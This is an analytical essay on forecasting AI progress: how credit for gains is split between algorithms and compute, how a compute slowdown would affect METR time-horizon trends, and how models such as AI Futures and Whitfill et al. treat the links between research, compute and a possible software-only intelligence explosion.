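There is no single correct way to divide the credit for AI progress between algorithms and compute, because the benefit of each depends on how much of the other is already in place. This would be true even if researchers knew the exact equation for performance.

The equation that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to image-recognition models makes this easy to see. With AlexNet's algorithms, data and compute, it predicts an accuracy of 60.7%. Take a hypothetical model with ten more years of algorithmic progress, 10,000 times the compute and the same amount of data:

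| Change from AlexNet | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| 10,000 times the compute | 77.9% |
| Ten years of better algorithms | 81.0% |
| Both | 86.0% |

With the same model and the same facts, better algorithms raise accuracy by 20.3 points, or 80% of the total improvement, if one adds them before the compute, but by only 8.2 points, or 32%, if one adds them after it. Whichever change comes first gets more credit because accuracy becomes harder to improve as it approaches its limit.

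Erdil and Besiroglu address this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method averages each factor's contribution across every possible order of adding the factors. In the example, this gives algorithms 56% of the credit and compute 44%.

After averaging, the division of credit no longer depends on order, but it still depends on which models are compared. Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a design from a few years later, algorithms get 71% of the credit. Between ResNeXt-101 and a later model called BiT-L, they get 25%. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives rough overall shares of 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data, but individual comparisons can differ from these.

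The split also depends on which quantity is being divided. In the 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that physical compute had grown about a million-fold since 2014 and that algorithms had added a factor of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of that growth in effective compute. When they used Shapley values to divide improvements in text prediction instead, the share for algorithms was 5% to 40%. Between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 Transformer, for example, algorithms accounted for 21% of the improvement and the Transformer's larger parameter count for the other 79%.

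That last division is especially doubtful. If Transformers make better use of extra parameters than LSTMs do, some of the benefit of those parameters depends on the new design and belongs to both factors jointly. Shapley values split a joint benefit evenly if the equation includes one, but they do not account for an effect that the equation leaves out.

### Old and new chess programs

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because old programs still exist and have precise ratings. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tested Stockfish 8, a modern program, with less and less computing power. It rates the program at about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 home computer. Stockfish 8 would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on a processor available in 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov three years later, so better software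 would have cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 100 to 1,000.

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered prizes for a more complete comparison. In his post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he asked how much of the improvement in chess software came from using faster machines. A similar question is whether the Transformer's advantage comes from its design or from the compute that developers now give it.

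How much credit hardware and software each receive depends on the level of performance used for the comparison. The program Fritz won the computer chess championship in 1995. Modern software could have matched its play with about 50 times less computation, while running Fritz itself on modern hardware could have done so for more than 1,000 times less money. By this measure, hardware contributed much more. But if the target is the best play of 2015, software contributed nearly everything, because Fritz could not reach that level at any practical speed. Each doubling of computing power helps an old program less than the one before. Similarly, AlexNet could not reach 88% accuracy by training for longer.

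Published estimates of hardware's share of progress in chess vary accordingly. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study by Adamczewski that found hardware about twice as important as software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the improvement in five fields, including chess, Go and weather prediction.

Historical records alone do not separate the effects of better hardware and better software, because old programs usually ran on old machines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* searched a large public rating list and found no old program running on a modern computer. Researchers had to test such combinations deliberately. When they did so for programs that solve logic problems, they found that new software on a 1999 computer solved about as many problems as old software on a 2019 one. For language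 models, the same test would mean training an LSTM with today's largest compute budgets, which would be expensive and produce a model that nobody wants to use.

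## What happens to forecasts when compute growth changes

A forecaster can divide past progress wrongly between compute and algorithms and still predict the total correctly, as long as every input keeps growing at its old rate. This is the best argument for multiplying the trends. The two hypothetical histories described earlier produce the same table of losses, although one has steady invention and the other has a design that gains more from extra compute. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the reducible loss in year 9 will be about 0.65 under either history.

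The division affects the forecast once compute departs from its trend. If compute growth slows to twofold a year after year 4, the predicted loss in year 9 is 0.80 under the history with steady invention and 0.89 under the other history.

The inputs may not keep growing together. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, warns in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Companies could reach one of these limits years before the others.

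### A slowdown worked through

Suppose that training compute has grown 4 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, so effective compute has grown 12 times. Compute growth then falls to 2 times a year, which is half the old rate on a logarithmic scale. The effect on the total depends on how much of the growth in efficiency came from growth in compute. In logarithms,

growth of effective compute = v × c + (1 − w + w × v) × a

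where c and a are the old growth rates of compute and efficiency, v is the new growth rate of compute as a fraction of the old one, and w is the share of efficiency growth that depends on compute.

Here v is 0.5. If w is 0, efficiency still triples each year and the total grows by a factor of 6. If w is 0.5, efficiency grows by a factor of 3^0.75, or 2.3, a year and the total by 4.6. If w is 1, efficiency grows by a factor of 3^0.5, or 1.7, a year and the total by 3.5. The table also covers an increase in compute growth from 4 to 8 times a year, which is a rise of half on a logarithmic scale.

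| Share of efficiency growth that depends on compute | Total per year, compute at 2× | After five years | Total per year, compute at 8× | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6× | 7,800× | 24× | 8 million× |
| Half | 4.6× | 2,000× | 32× | 31 million× |
| All | 3.5× | 500× | 42× | 124 million× |

On the old trend, effective compute would have grown about 250,000-fold in five years. With slower compute growth, the same increase would take 6.9 years if efficiency growth doesn't depend on compute, 8.2 years if half of it does, and 10 years if all of it does.

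A forecaster who treats the trends as separate will therefore underestimate the effect of a slowdown or a speedup. If efficiency growth depends entirely on compute, this forecaster overestimates the five-year total by a factor of 16 in the slowdown and underestimates it by the same factor in the speedup. The speedup is probably harder to achieve, because part of any extra spending goes into higher prices while chips are scarce, and researchers need time to turn additional experiments into better methods.

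Nobody has measured w directly, but the fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer give a rough value for the part that comes from scale. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.39, so if compute grows fourfold a year, the gain rises about 1.7-fold a year. On a log scale, that is 49% of a threefold yearly gain, close to the middle row of the table. This estimate applies only if the forecaster measures efficiency against LSTMs, and it relies on extrapolating the curves far beyond the experiments. Researchers' need for compute to run experiments would raise w further, though estimates of that effect are inconclusive.

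These two effects also differ in timing. If the next training run is smaller than the trend implied, the gains that depend on scale are smaller in that run. A shortage of experiments has a later effect, because it delays methods that would have taken months or years to arrive anyway.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

The most detailed study of a compute slowdown uses a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has an expected 50% chance of completing. AI systems are usually several times faster than a skilled person on the tasks they complete.

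METR pays specialists to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity that a program can score, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean AI can do a day of ordinary office work.

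Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or 3.3× a year.

### A model in which algorithms follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations. In the letters used here,

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × K^λ

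Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency multiplier and K is experiment compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation has the same form as the research equation in *GATE*, with experiment compute in place of research spending. A positive β again means that gains get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to K^λ / A^β. If K grows faster than A can keep up with, this ratio rises and so does the growth of A. If K grows too slowly, the ratio falls. The growth of A therefore settles at the rate that keeps the ratio constant:

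growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of K

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months, because compute has grown so quickly. They then assume that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, which gives

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period if the rest of the model is right. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14. This is the case in which w equals 1.

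The proportional result comes from assuming that experiment compute is the only input to research. The steady trends do not show that w is 1, because the horizon and compute would also have followed straight lines on a logarithmic scale if A had grown for reasons unrelated to compute.

Their results show how much that assumption matters. They estimate γ at about 0.45 and the growth of A at about 3.5× a year. If compute grows 4× a year, these values give a doubling time of 6.9 months, which almost exactly matches METR's trend. Halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to 9.4 months if A kept growing at 3.5× a year, or to 13.8 months if A's growth slowed in proportion.

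To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. They chose two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated additional time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks.

A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups. The horizon rose more slowly at the top end, possibly because Meta trained every Llama size on the same text, which left the largest model short of data. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, so they provide reasonable support for a constant γ. But the algorithms are the same within each family, so the test provides no evidence on whether A depends on compute.

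They also tried a version in which research needs staff as well as experiments, with a weight of 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on compute. In this version, OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year, and halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, despite the large weight on labour, because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute and so added little to the growth of research.

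A developer could soften a slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training. Suppose final training runs take a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, and the developer doubles that share to a fifth. Training compute doubles and experiment compute falls by 11%. With λ/β at 0.95, the value Whitfill and colleagues take from earlier work, effective compute is about 1.8 times what it would otherwise have been. That gain is less than a year of past growth, and a developer can repeat the shift only a few times before it runs out of experiments to cut.

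### The projected delays

For a projection, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which the technology news site The Information had reported. They assumed that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

If compute growth slows, an AI system with a 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-week horizon would come about 2 years late, and a one-month horizon at 80% reliability about 7 years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. For example, if growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives in 2030, while one due in 2033 arrives in 2038.

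These delays could be longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute grows, the fit to the Llama and Qwen data improved slightly, and the delay for a one-week horizon grew from 2 years to 7. Thirty data points from two model families are too few to show whether γ is constant or declining, and that choice matters more than whether staff are included.

The projection also keeps one trend separate, with computation per dollar improving at its 2018–2025 rate regardless of how much OpenAI and its competitors spend. If the whole industry slowed its chip orders, prices would probably fall, and each dollar would buy more compute than projected. A slowdown caused by a shortage of chips would have the opposite effect.

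### Progress that speeds up without more compute

The assumption most likely to fail is that neither people nor AI systems limit research. If AI can do research, better algorithms make AI systems better at it, and those systems then find still better algorithms. Progress could then accelerate with no extra compute, a possibility called a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes this does not happen, and they state that it is accurate only until such an acceleration begins.

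Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance of this acceleration at about 60% once AI has fully automated AI research. The outcome depends on r, a measure of the returns to software research. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Because that range extends so far on both sides of 1, the 60% figure is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

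Some evidence suggests that AI has already weakened the link between compute growth and AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives the main results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

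This pattern cannot occur if capability growth is always proportional to compute growth. However, outsiders cannot check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Infobae adds that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, both of which would exaggerate the acceleration.

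Even if the finding is right, compute matters because AI systems that do research run on chips. A company whose compute stops growing can run more of these systems only by reducing the compute each one needs or by taking chips away from training and experiments. AI labour therefore makes w smaller than 1 but probably doesn't reduce it to 0.

METR's time-horizon data also fit poorly with a fixed proportion between compute growth and time-horizon growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post about METR's revised estimates, puts recent time-horizon growth at about 10× a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. AI Futures Project uses a doubling time of about four months. If a seven-month doubling time went with fourfold annual growth in compute, a four-month doubling time would require compute to grow about 11-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models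 grows about 5-fold a year.

One explanation for the faster trend is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, which had used very little before 2024. Both *METR Time Horizons* and Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project predicted that horizon growth would slow once reinforcement learning used a large share of compute. In that case the faster trend is temporary, and a forecaster should not extend it even if total compute keeps growing as before.

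Some of the change may also come from the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included. METR had measured how long humans took for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

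METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to test is a large part of algorithmic research, so a trend in coding tasks may overstate how far AI can replace researchers.

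### How linked rates change a forecast's range

Dependence between the trends also affects how wide a forecast's range should be. Let h, s and a be the yearly growth of price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency in orders of magnitude. Growth in effective compute is their sum, and its variance is

Var(h + s + a) = Var(h) + Var(s) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(h, s) + 2 Cov(h, a) + 2 Cov(s, a)

The covariance of two growth rates is positive if they tend to be above or below expectations together. Forecasters who draw the rates for hardware, spending and algorithmic progress independently in a simulation set all three covariances to zero.

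Suppose each rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, so a typical error is a factor of about 1.26. The table shows the standard deviation of the total and, if the errors are normally distributed, the 95% range around a central estimate of 12× a year.

| Correlation between each pair of rates | Standard deviation of the total | Range for one year | Range after five years |
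|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 5.5× to 26× | 5,000× to 12 million× |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 4× to 36× | 1,000× to 63 million× |
| 1 | 0.30 | 3× to 46× | 300× to 217 million× |

The five-year ranges assume that each rate is constant but unknown, so any error in estimating it builds up in the same direction every year. If the rates varied at random from year to year, fast and slow years would partly cancel. The standard deviation after five years with uncorrelated rates would be 0.39 orders of magnitude instead of 0.87.

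Spending probably correlates positively with algorithmic progress and, while chips are scarce, negatively with price-performance. If all three rates were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be 0.17. A correlation of −0.5 between spending and price-performance, with none elsewhere, lowers it to 0.14. If spending also has a correlation of 0.5 with algorithmic progress, the two covariances cancel and the standard deviation returns to 0.17.

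A forecaster who ignored both links would then report the right range by luck. The same approach would give the wrong forecast for a scenario with a fixed budget, because holding spending constant changes the expected values of both other rates. Over a decade, higher spending also pays for new factories and better chips, which could make the correlation between spending and price-performance positive. A range that suited next year's forecast would then be too narrow for 2036.

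Errors in estimates from past data often offset each other too. Whitfill and colleagues calculate algorithmic progress as whatever growth in the time horizon compute does not explain:

growth rate of A = (growth rate of Y)/γ − growth rate of C

If a forecaster underestimates γ, they will overestimate A by just enough to reproduce the past growth of Y. With compute growing 4× a year, a γ of 0.45 implies that A grows 3.5× a year, and a γ of 0.6 implies 1.9×. Both give a doubling time of 6.9 months for Y. A simulation that draws γ and A independently would therefore give too wide a range for Y if compute stays on trend.

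The errors no longer cancel after a slowdown. If compute growth halves and A is independent of it, the doubling time is 9.4 months with the lower γ and 10.6 months with the higher one. A forecaster therefore needs to calculate a separate range for each path of compute growth.

### Models that could replace the product

The smallest change to the formula is to replace the number A with a function of compute:

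E = C × A(C)

If the efficiency gain A grows with compute C as C^0.39, as the fitted curves imply for the Transformer relative to the LSTM, then effective compute E grows as C^1.39. Even without new inventions, effective compute then grows 6.9-fold a year when compute grows fourfold, and 2.6-fold when compute grows twofold. To use this form, a forecaster has to know how the gain changes up to the scale of the forecast, which usually means extrapolating. Each major improvement needs its own function, and those functions don't cover improvements not yet invented.

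A research production function, such as the equation for dA/dt above, accounts for new inventions. It requires data on experiment compute and research staff, an estimate of how well compute can substitute for researchers, and an estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. The data are mostly secret, and published estimates disagree about whether compute and researchers are substitutes at all.

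*GATE* also calculates spending instead of taking it as an input. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital. AI raises output by automating work, and the extra output pays for further investment. In an optional version, investors are unsure how much compute automation needs and revise their estimates as they learn more, so a disappointing result can reduce both chip purchases and research. A forecaster using this model has to estimate how AI affects the whole economy, which is harder to measure than any of the three original trends.

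Direct extrapolation extends the trend in METR's time horizon, or another measure of capability, to a later date without separating hardware, spending and algorithmic progress. This requires only a good measure and confidence that the inputs will keep growing as they have. To estimate the effect of a change in compute growth, a forecaster also needs a rule linking compute to capability, like the one from Whitfill and colleagues, who offer a web tool that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons.

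Time horizons may also be an uneven measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons would have grown rapidly across the easier range even if models' underlying ability improved steadily. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time people take, which makes extrapolating from longer horizons more reasonable.

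A larger concern is that the trend may not apply to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. The length of the research tasks that the models could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but they concern the work that forecasters usually want to predict.

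Splitting the product into more factors does not solve the problem. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, divides computing efficiency into four factors: chips, number formats, model architecture, and systems such as software and scheduling. Lu calls the split only heuristic because the four interact strongly, and treats the observed rate of improvement as a property of all of them together. Forecasting each factor separately would mean accounting for possible interactions between six pairs of trends instead of three.

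### How the AI Futures model handles the links

The AI Futures model combines a research production function with an extrapolation of METR's time horizon. It is the most complete of these models on the research side, but it leaves out other dependences:

| Model | Gains depend on scale | Compute or spending drives research | AI contributes to research | Demand affects chip prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
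| Simple product | No | No | No | No |
| Efficiency as a function of compute | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whitfill and colleagues | No | Yes, compute | No | No |
| *GATE* | No | Yes, spending | Indirectly, through higher output | Yes |
| AI Futures model | No | Yes, compute | Yes | No |

The model divides a company's compute among training, experiments and AI systems that write code. Experiment compute and coding labour together determine how fast the company can test ideas. By default, the model treats them as slight complements, so extra coders help less when experiment compute is scarce. The model multiplies the speed of testing by research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The result determines how fast software efficiency grows, though further gains become harder as efficiency rises.

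A compute slowdown means smaller training runs, fewer experiments and fewer AI coders. It also makes the AI systems less capable than they would have been, so they contribute less to the next round of research. But the forecaster chooses the path of compute as an input, so a breakthrough in algorithms does not attract more spending or raise the price of chips in the forecast.

The last step is still E = C × A, where A is a single number for software efficiency, measured against present-day training methods. The model therefore cannot represent a future method that gains more from scale than present ones do.

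With median settings, AI Futures Project's earlier model predicted that an AI system would surpass the best human programmers in January 2027. Its new model, which includes the added links, predicts December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the difference to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and about another to treating experiment compute as an input to research. About two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns. The remaining year comes from new parameter estimates.

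The assumed shape of the capability trend matters as much as all these changes combined. Under the default settings, each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing this with a plain exponential trend delays the predicted full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With the more recent doubling time of four months, the plain exponential trend gives 2030.

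The forecasters also use their own judgment to adjust the model's output. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The model has no separate term for data and implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. If compute growth changed, a forecaster would have to check that trend too.

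## How much progress remains when compute is held fixed

If training compute stopped growing, developers would keep the efficiency gains they already have, but the gains that depend on scale would stop increasing. Further progress would have to come from new methods or better data. If efficiency (A) were separable from compute, its growth rate would not change. Measurements suggest that efficiency at a fixed amount of training compute has improved by a factor of about 1.6 to 5 a year. The low end comes from small training runs, and the high end comes from a comparison that may include help from larger models.

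### Which compute stops growing

The effect of a freeze depends on which use of compute it covers:

| What stops growing | What this holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training run | Growth in the advantage of methods that work better at scale | Invention of new methods, with more experiments each year |
| Experiment compute | Tests of new ideas, especially large tests | Gains from using existing methods in larger runs |
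| Compute for AI systems that do research | Growth in the number of these systems | Gains in how much research each chip supports |

Discussions of frozen compute often confuse having less compute than competitors with having compute that no longer grows. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, asks whether AI can advance with frozen compute and offers DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. This shows that a company can build a strong model with less compute than its competitors, but not what happens when compute stops growing, because DeepSeek's run was still very large by historical standards. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale.

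Josephson, a co-author of the study by Sanderson and colleagues, also argues that researchers need large amounts of compute to find the most valuable improvements, because those improvements show little benefit in small runs. But some methods that help more at scale, such as the Transformer, took little compute to discover.

Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few experiments are as large as the biggest training runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. If that is right, researchers could still test many ideas that need scale, even with experiment compute frozen at today's level.

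Freezing the size of the largest training run while experiment compute kept rising might even speed up research for a time. One version of Whitfill and Wu's model assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. If that is right, companies could run more experiments each year, because they would have more compute for them and each experiment would stay about the same size.

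### Progress at a constant 10^18 FLOP

In an August 2026 note, Forethought compares algorithmic progress as compute grew with progress at a constant 10^18 FLOP, which is what one H100 can perform in about half an hour at typical utilisation. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months, and 155-fold at constant compute, doubling about every 13 months.

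Both figures come from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. In the latest version, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 62 times as much compute to match an early-style Transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying by 2.6 for the scale-invariant improvements gives about 160 times.

| Version of the study | Period | Gain along the historical path | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Doubling times |
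|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, as Forethought uses it | 2017–2025 | 21,400× | 155× | 7 and 13 months |
| Latest curves, extended to 10^23 FLOP | 2017–2025 | about 7,100× | about 160× | 7.5 and 13 months |
| Latest text | 2012–2023 | 3,360× | about 160× | 11 and 18 months |

Gundlach and colleagues report the 3,360×, but the other figures in the last two rows are calculated here from rounded coefficients. The revision barely changes Forethought's doubling times, but the choice of dates changes them a lot. Most of the gain came from the Transformer, so starting the period in 2017 spreads that gain over fewer years and shortens the doubling time. Epoch AI's post on software progress spreads a similar total over a longer period and gets 2.2× a year, while Forethought's 7-month doubling time implies about 3.5×.

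The answer also depends on whether the Transformer or the LSTM is given the 10^18 FLOP. The latest curves give 160× if the Transformer has that budget and about 58× if the LSTM does. An early version of the paper put all algorithmic progress at that scale at only 20×, less than the 32× it attributed to a decade of Moore's law. The choice of design explains part of the gap between 20× and 160×, but not all of it. The 160× figure is the relevant one for effective compute because it measures how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a modern run.

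Forethought's comparison shows how measured algorithmic progress depends on the size of training runs, not what would happen if compute stopped growing. If developers had been able to use 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and never any more, their algorithms would still have gained the same 7,100× by 2025 as on the historical path, because that number depends only on the methods and compute available at the end. Almost all of the gain would have come as soon as they adopted the Transformer and divided compute well between parameters and data. Progress looks slower at 10^18 FLOP because those runs are small, and it would have looked slower still at 10^15.

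The short average doubling time is therefore largely due to one jump, the Transformer. Without it, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues count at 10^18 FLOP amount to only 2.6×, or one doubling about every six years between 2017 and 2025. A forecaster who extrapolates the 13-month doubling time assumes that researchers will keep making discoveries as valuable as the Transformer.

### Data and post-training at fixed compute

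The six-year doubling time understates total progress at fixed compute because it leaves out better data. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author found a combined gain of 1.57× a year from better recipes and datasets, or one doubling every 18 months. All of their recipes used Transformers, so this figure excludes the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers.

A comparison of much larger models suggests faster progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with about the same training compute. Epoch AI's post converts this into a gain of 2× to 5× a year, using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models. However, MMLU gives only a narrow view of ability, and the comparison cannot separate out any help that gpt-oss-20b got from larger models, which would not have existed if all training runs had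 stayed at GPT-3's size.

Post-training can also improve a model's abilities without a larger pretraining run. The same post lists estimates of 5× to 30× for individual post-training methods, and about 10× on science and mathematics tests for the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. It also cites Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training as a whole, which Anthropic does not explain.

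These gains may still depend on the size of the base model. A model that never solves a problem learns little from reinforcement learning. Forethought says small models seem to level off far below large ones. It thinks post-training gains probably depend strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. Epoch's post suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, freezing models at GPT-2's size would have blocked this kind of progress, while freezing them at GPT-4's size would have left much of it possible.

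### Why scale dependence could lower or raise future gains

If much of the past growth in A came from larger training runs, research at constant compute was less productive than the overall trend suggests. A forecaster who expects the future to resemble the past should then lower the forecast for progress at constant compute, to a doubling time nearer to 13 months than to 7.

Forethought also gives reasons scale dependence could raise the forecast. If each level of compute makes new improvements possible, past discoveries are a weaker guide to what researchers could find at today's level. With compute frozen at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP, researchers might still have many valuable methods to find, including some that would have looked useless in earlier runs.

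Scale can also make a good idea easier to recognise. Researchers compare a new method with a carefully tuned older one, and they may miss a gain of 1.2×. If the gain is 100× in a larger run, even a crude implementation of the new method will outperform the older one. A method that would give a 3× gain today might also give a far larger one if researchers discovered it later, with more compute available.

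The argument for lower gains has better support because it rests on measured differences between methods. Forethought relies partly on analogies to argue that larger scale leaves more to discover. It notes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things no other primate's can, and that good organisation probably helps 10,000 people more than it helps ten. These analogies make the idea plausible but don't show how many methods remain undiscovered at any given level of compute. Forethought calls the overall effect uncertain.

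### Recent progress and the size of training runs

Epoch AI claims in a post that capabilities have improved in the last year without much growth in training compute. If so, that is a reason to doubt that progress needs ever larger training runs. Epoch AI considers better data a more likely explanation for the improvement than methods whose benefits grow with scale.

Recent figures only partly support the claim. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives an average growth rate of 5× a year since 2020 for the training compute of frontier language models. This average does not show how fast compute grew in the last year. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown 5× over that year, it would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

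Capability kept rising in the meantime. Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so Epoch may have missed a larger run, and the claim has been shown to hold only for the largest known run.

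Other uses of compute grew. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's total compute grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The extra compute could have gone to experiments, generating training data, or serving customers. Recent progress is therefore some evidence that capability can rise while the largest training run stays about the same size, but not that it can rise while total compute stays fixed.

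### Whether software could accelerate alone

In a software-only intelligence explosion, progress accelerates without extra compute. This requires r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, to stay above 1 once AI does the research.

Epoch AI's post argues that existing estimates of r attribute to research some gains that came from larger training runs. Suppose that efficiency has grown 3× a year and research effort 2.5× a year. Dividing the logarithm of 3 by the logarithm of 2.5 gives an r of 1.2, enough for an explosion. If half of the efficiency growth came from larger runs, research produced only the other half, and r at constant compute is 0.6.

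The post also makes a correction that raises r. Most published estimates of r assume that efficiency grows 3× a year, but the post suggests 10× is closer. In the example, 10× a year raises r to 2.5, or to about 1.26 if half of the growth came from larger runs. The result falls below 1 only if larger runs contributed more than about 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The two corrections interact because larger runs may account for part of the 10× growth. Nobody has measured both the growth rate and the share due to larger runs on the same set of models.

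Several kinds of improvement could escape the limit. AI systems doing research might find many scale-invariant methods, or new methods that gain much more from today's compute than current ones do. Better data might also be enough, for example if AI systems could design better practice problems for reinforcement learning. According to the post, large gains of this kind are probably not easy to find, since human researchers would probably have found them already. That is weaker evidence about what AI systems would find, because they could far outnumber human researchers. The post still puts the chance of a 100,000× efficiency gain within a single year at about 15%, although its author now considers an explosion less likely than before.

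### Tadepalli's simulations

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways better AI speeds up AI research. AI systems can take over more research tasks, and they can do more work per chip on the tasks they already perform. Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If AI systems only take over more tasks, a fixed number of chips must be spread across more work.

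An explosion occurs in the model if each doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling on both measures. For efficiency, the test is

r_E = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

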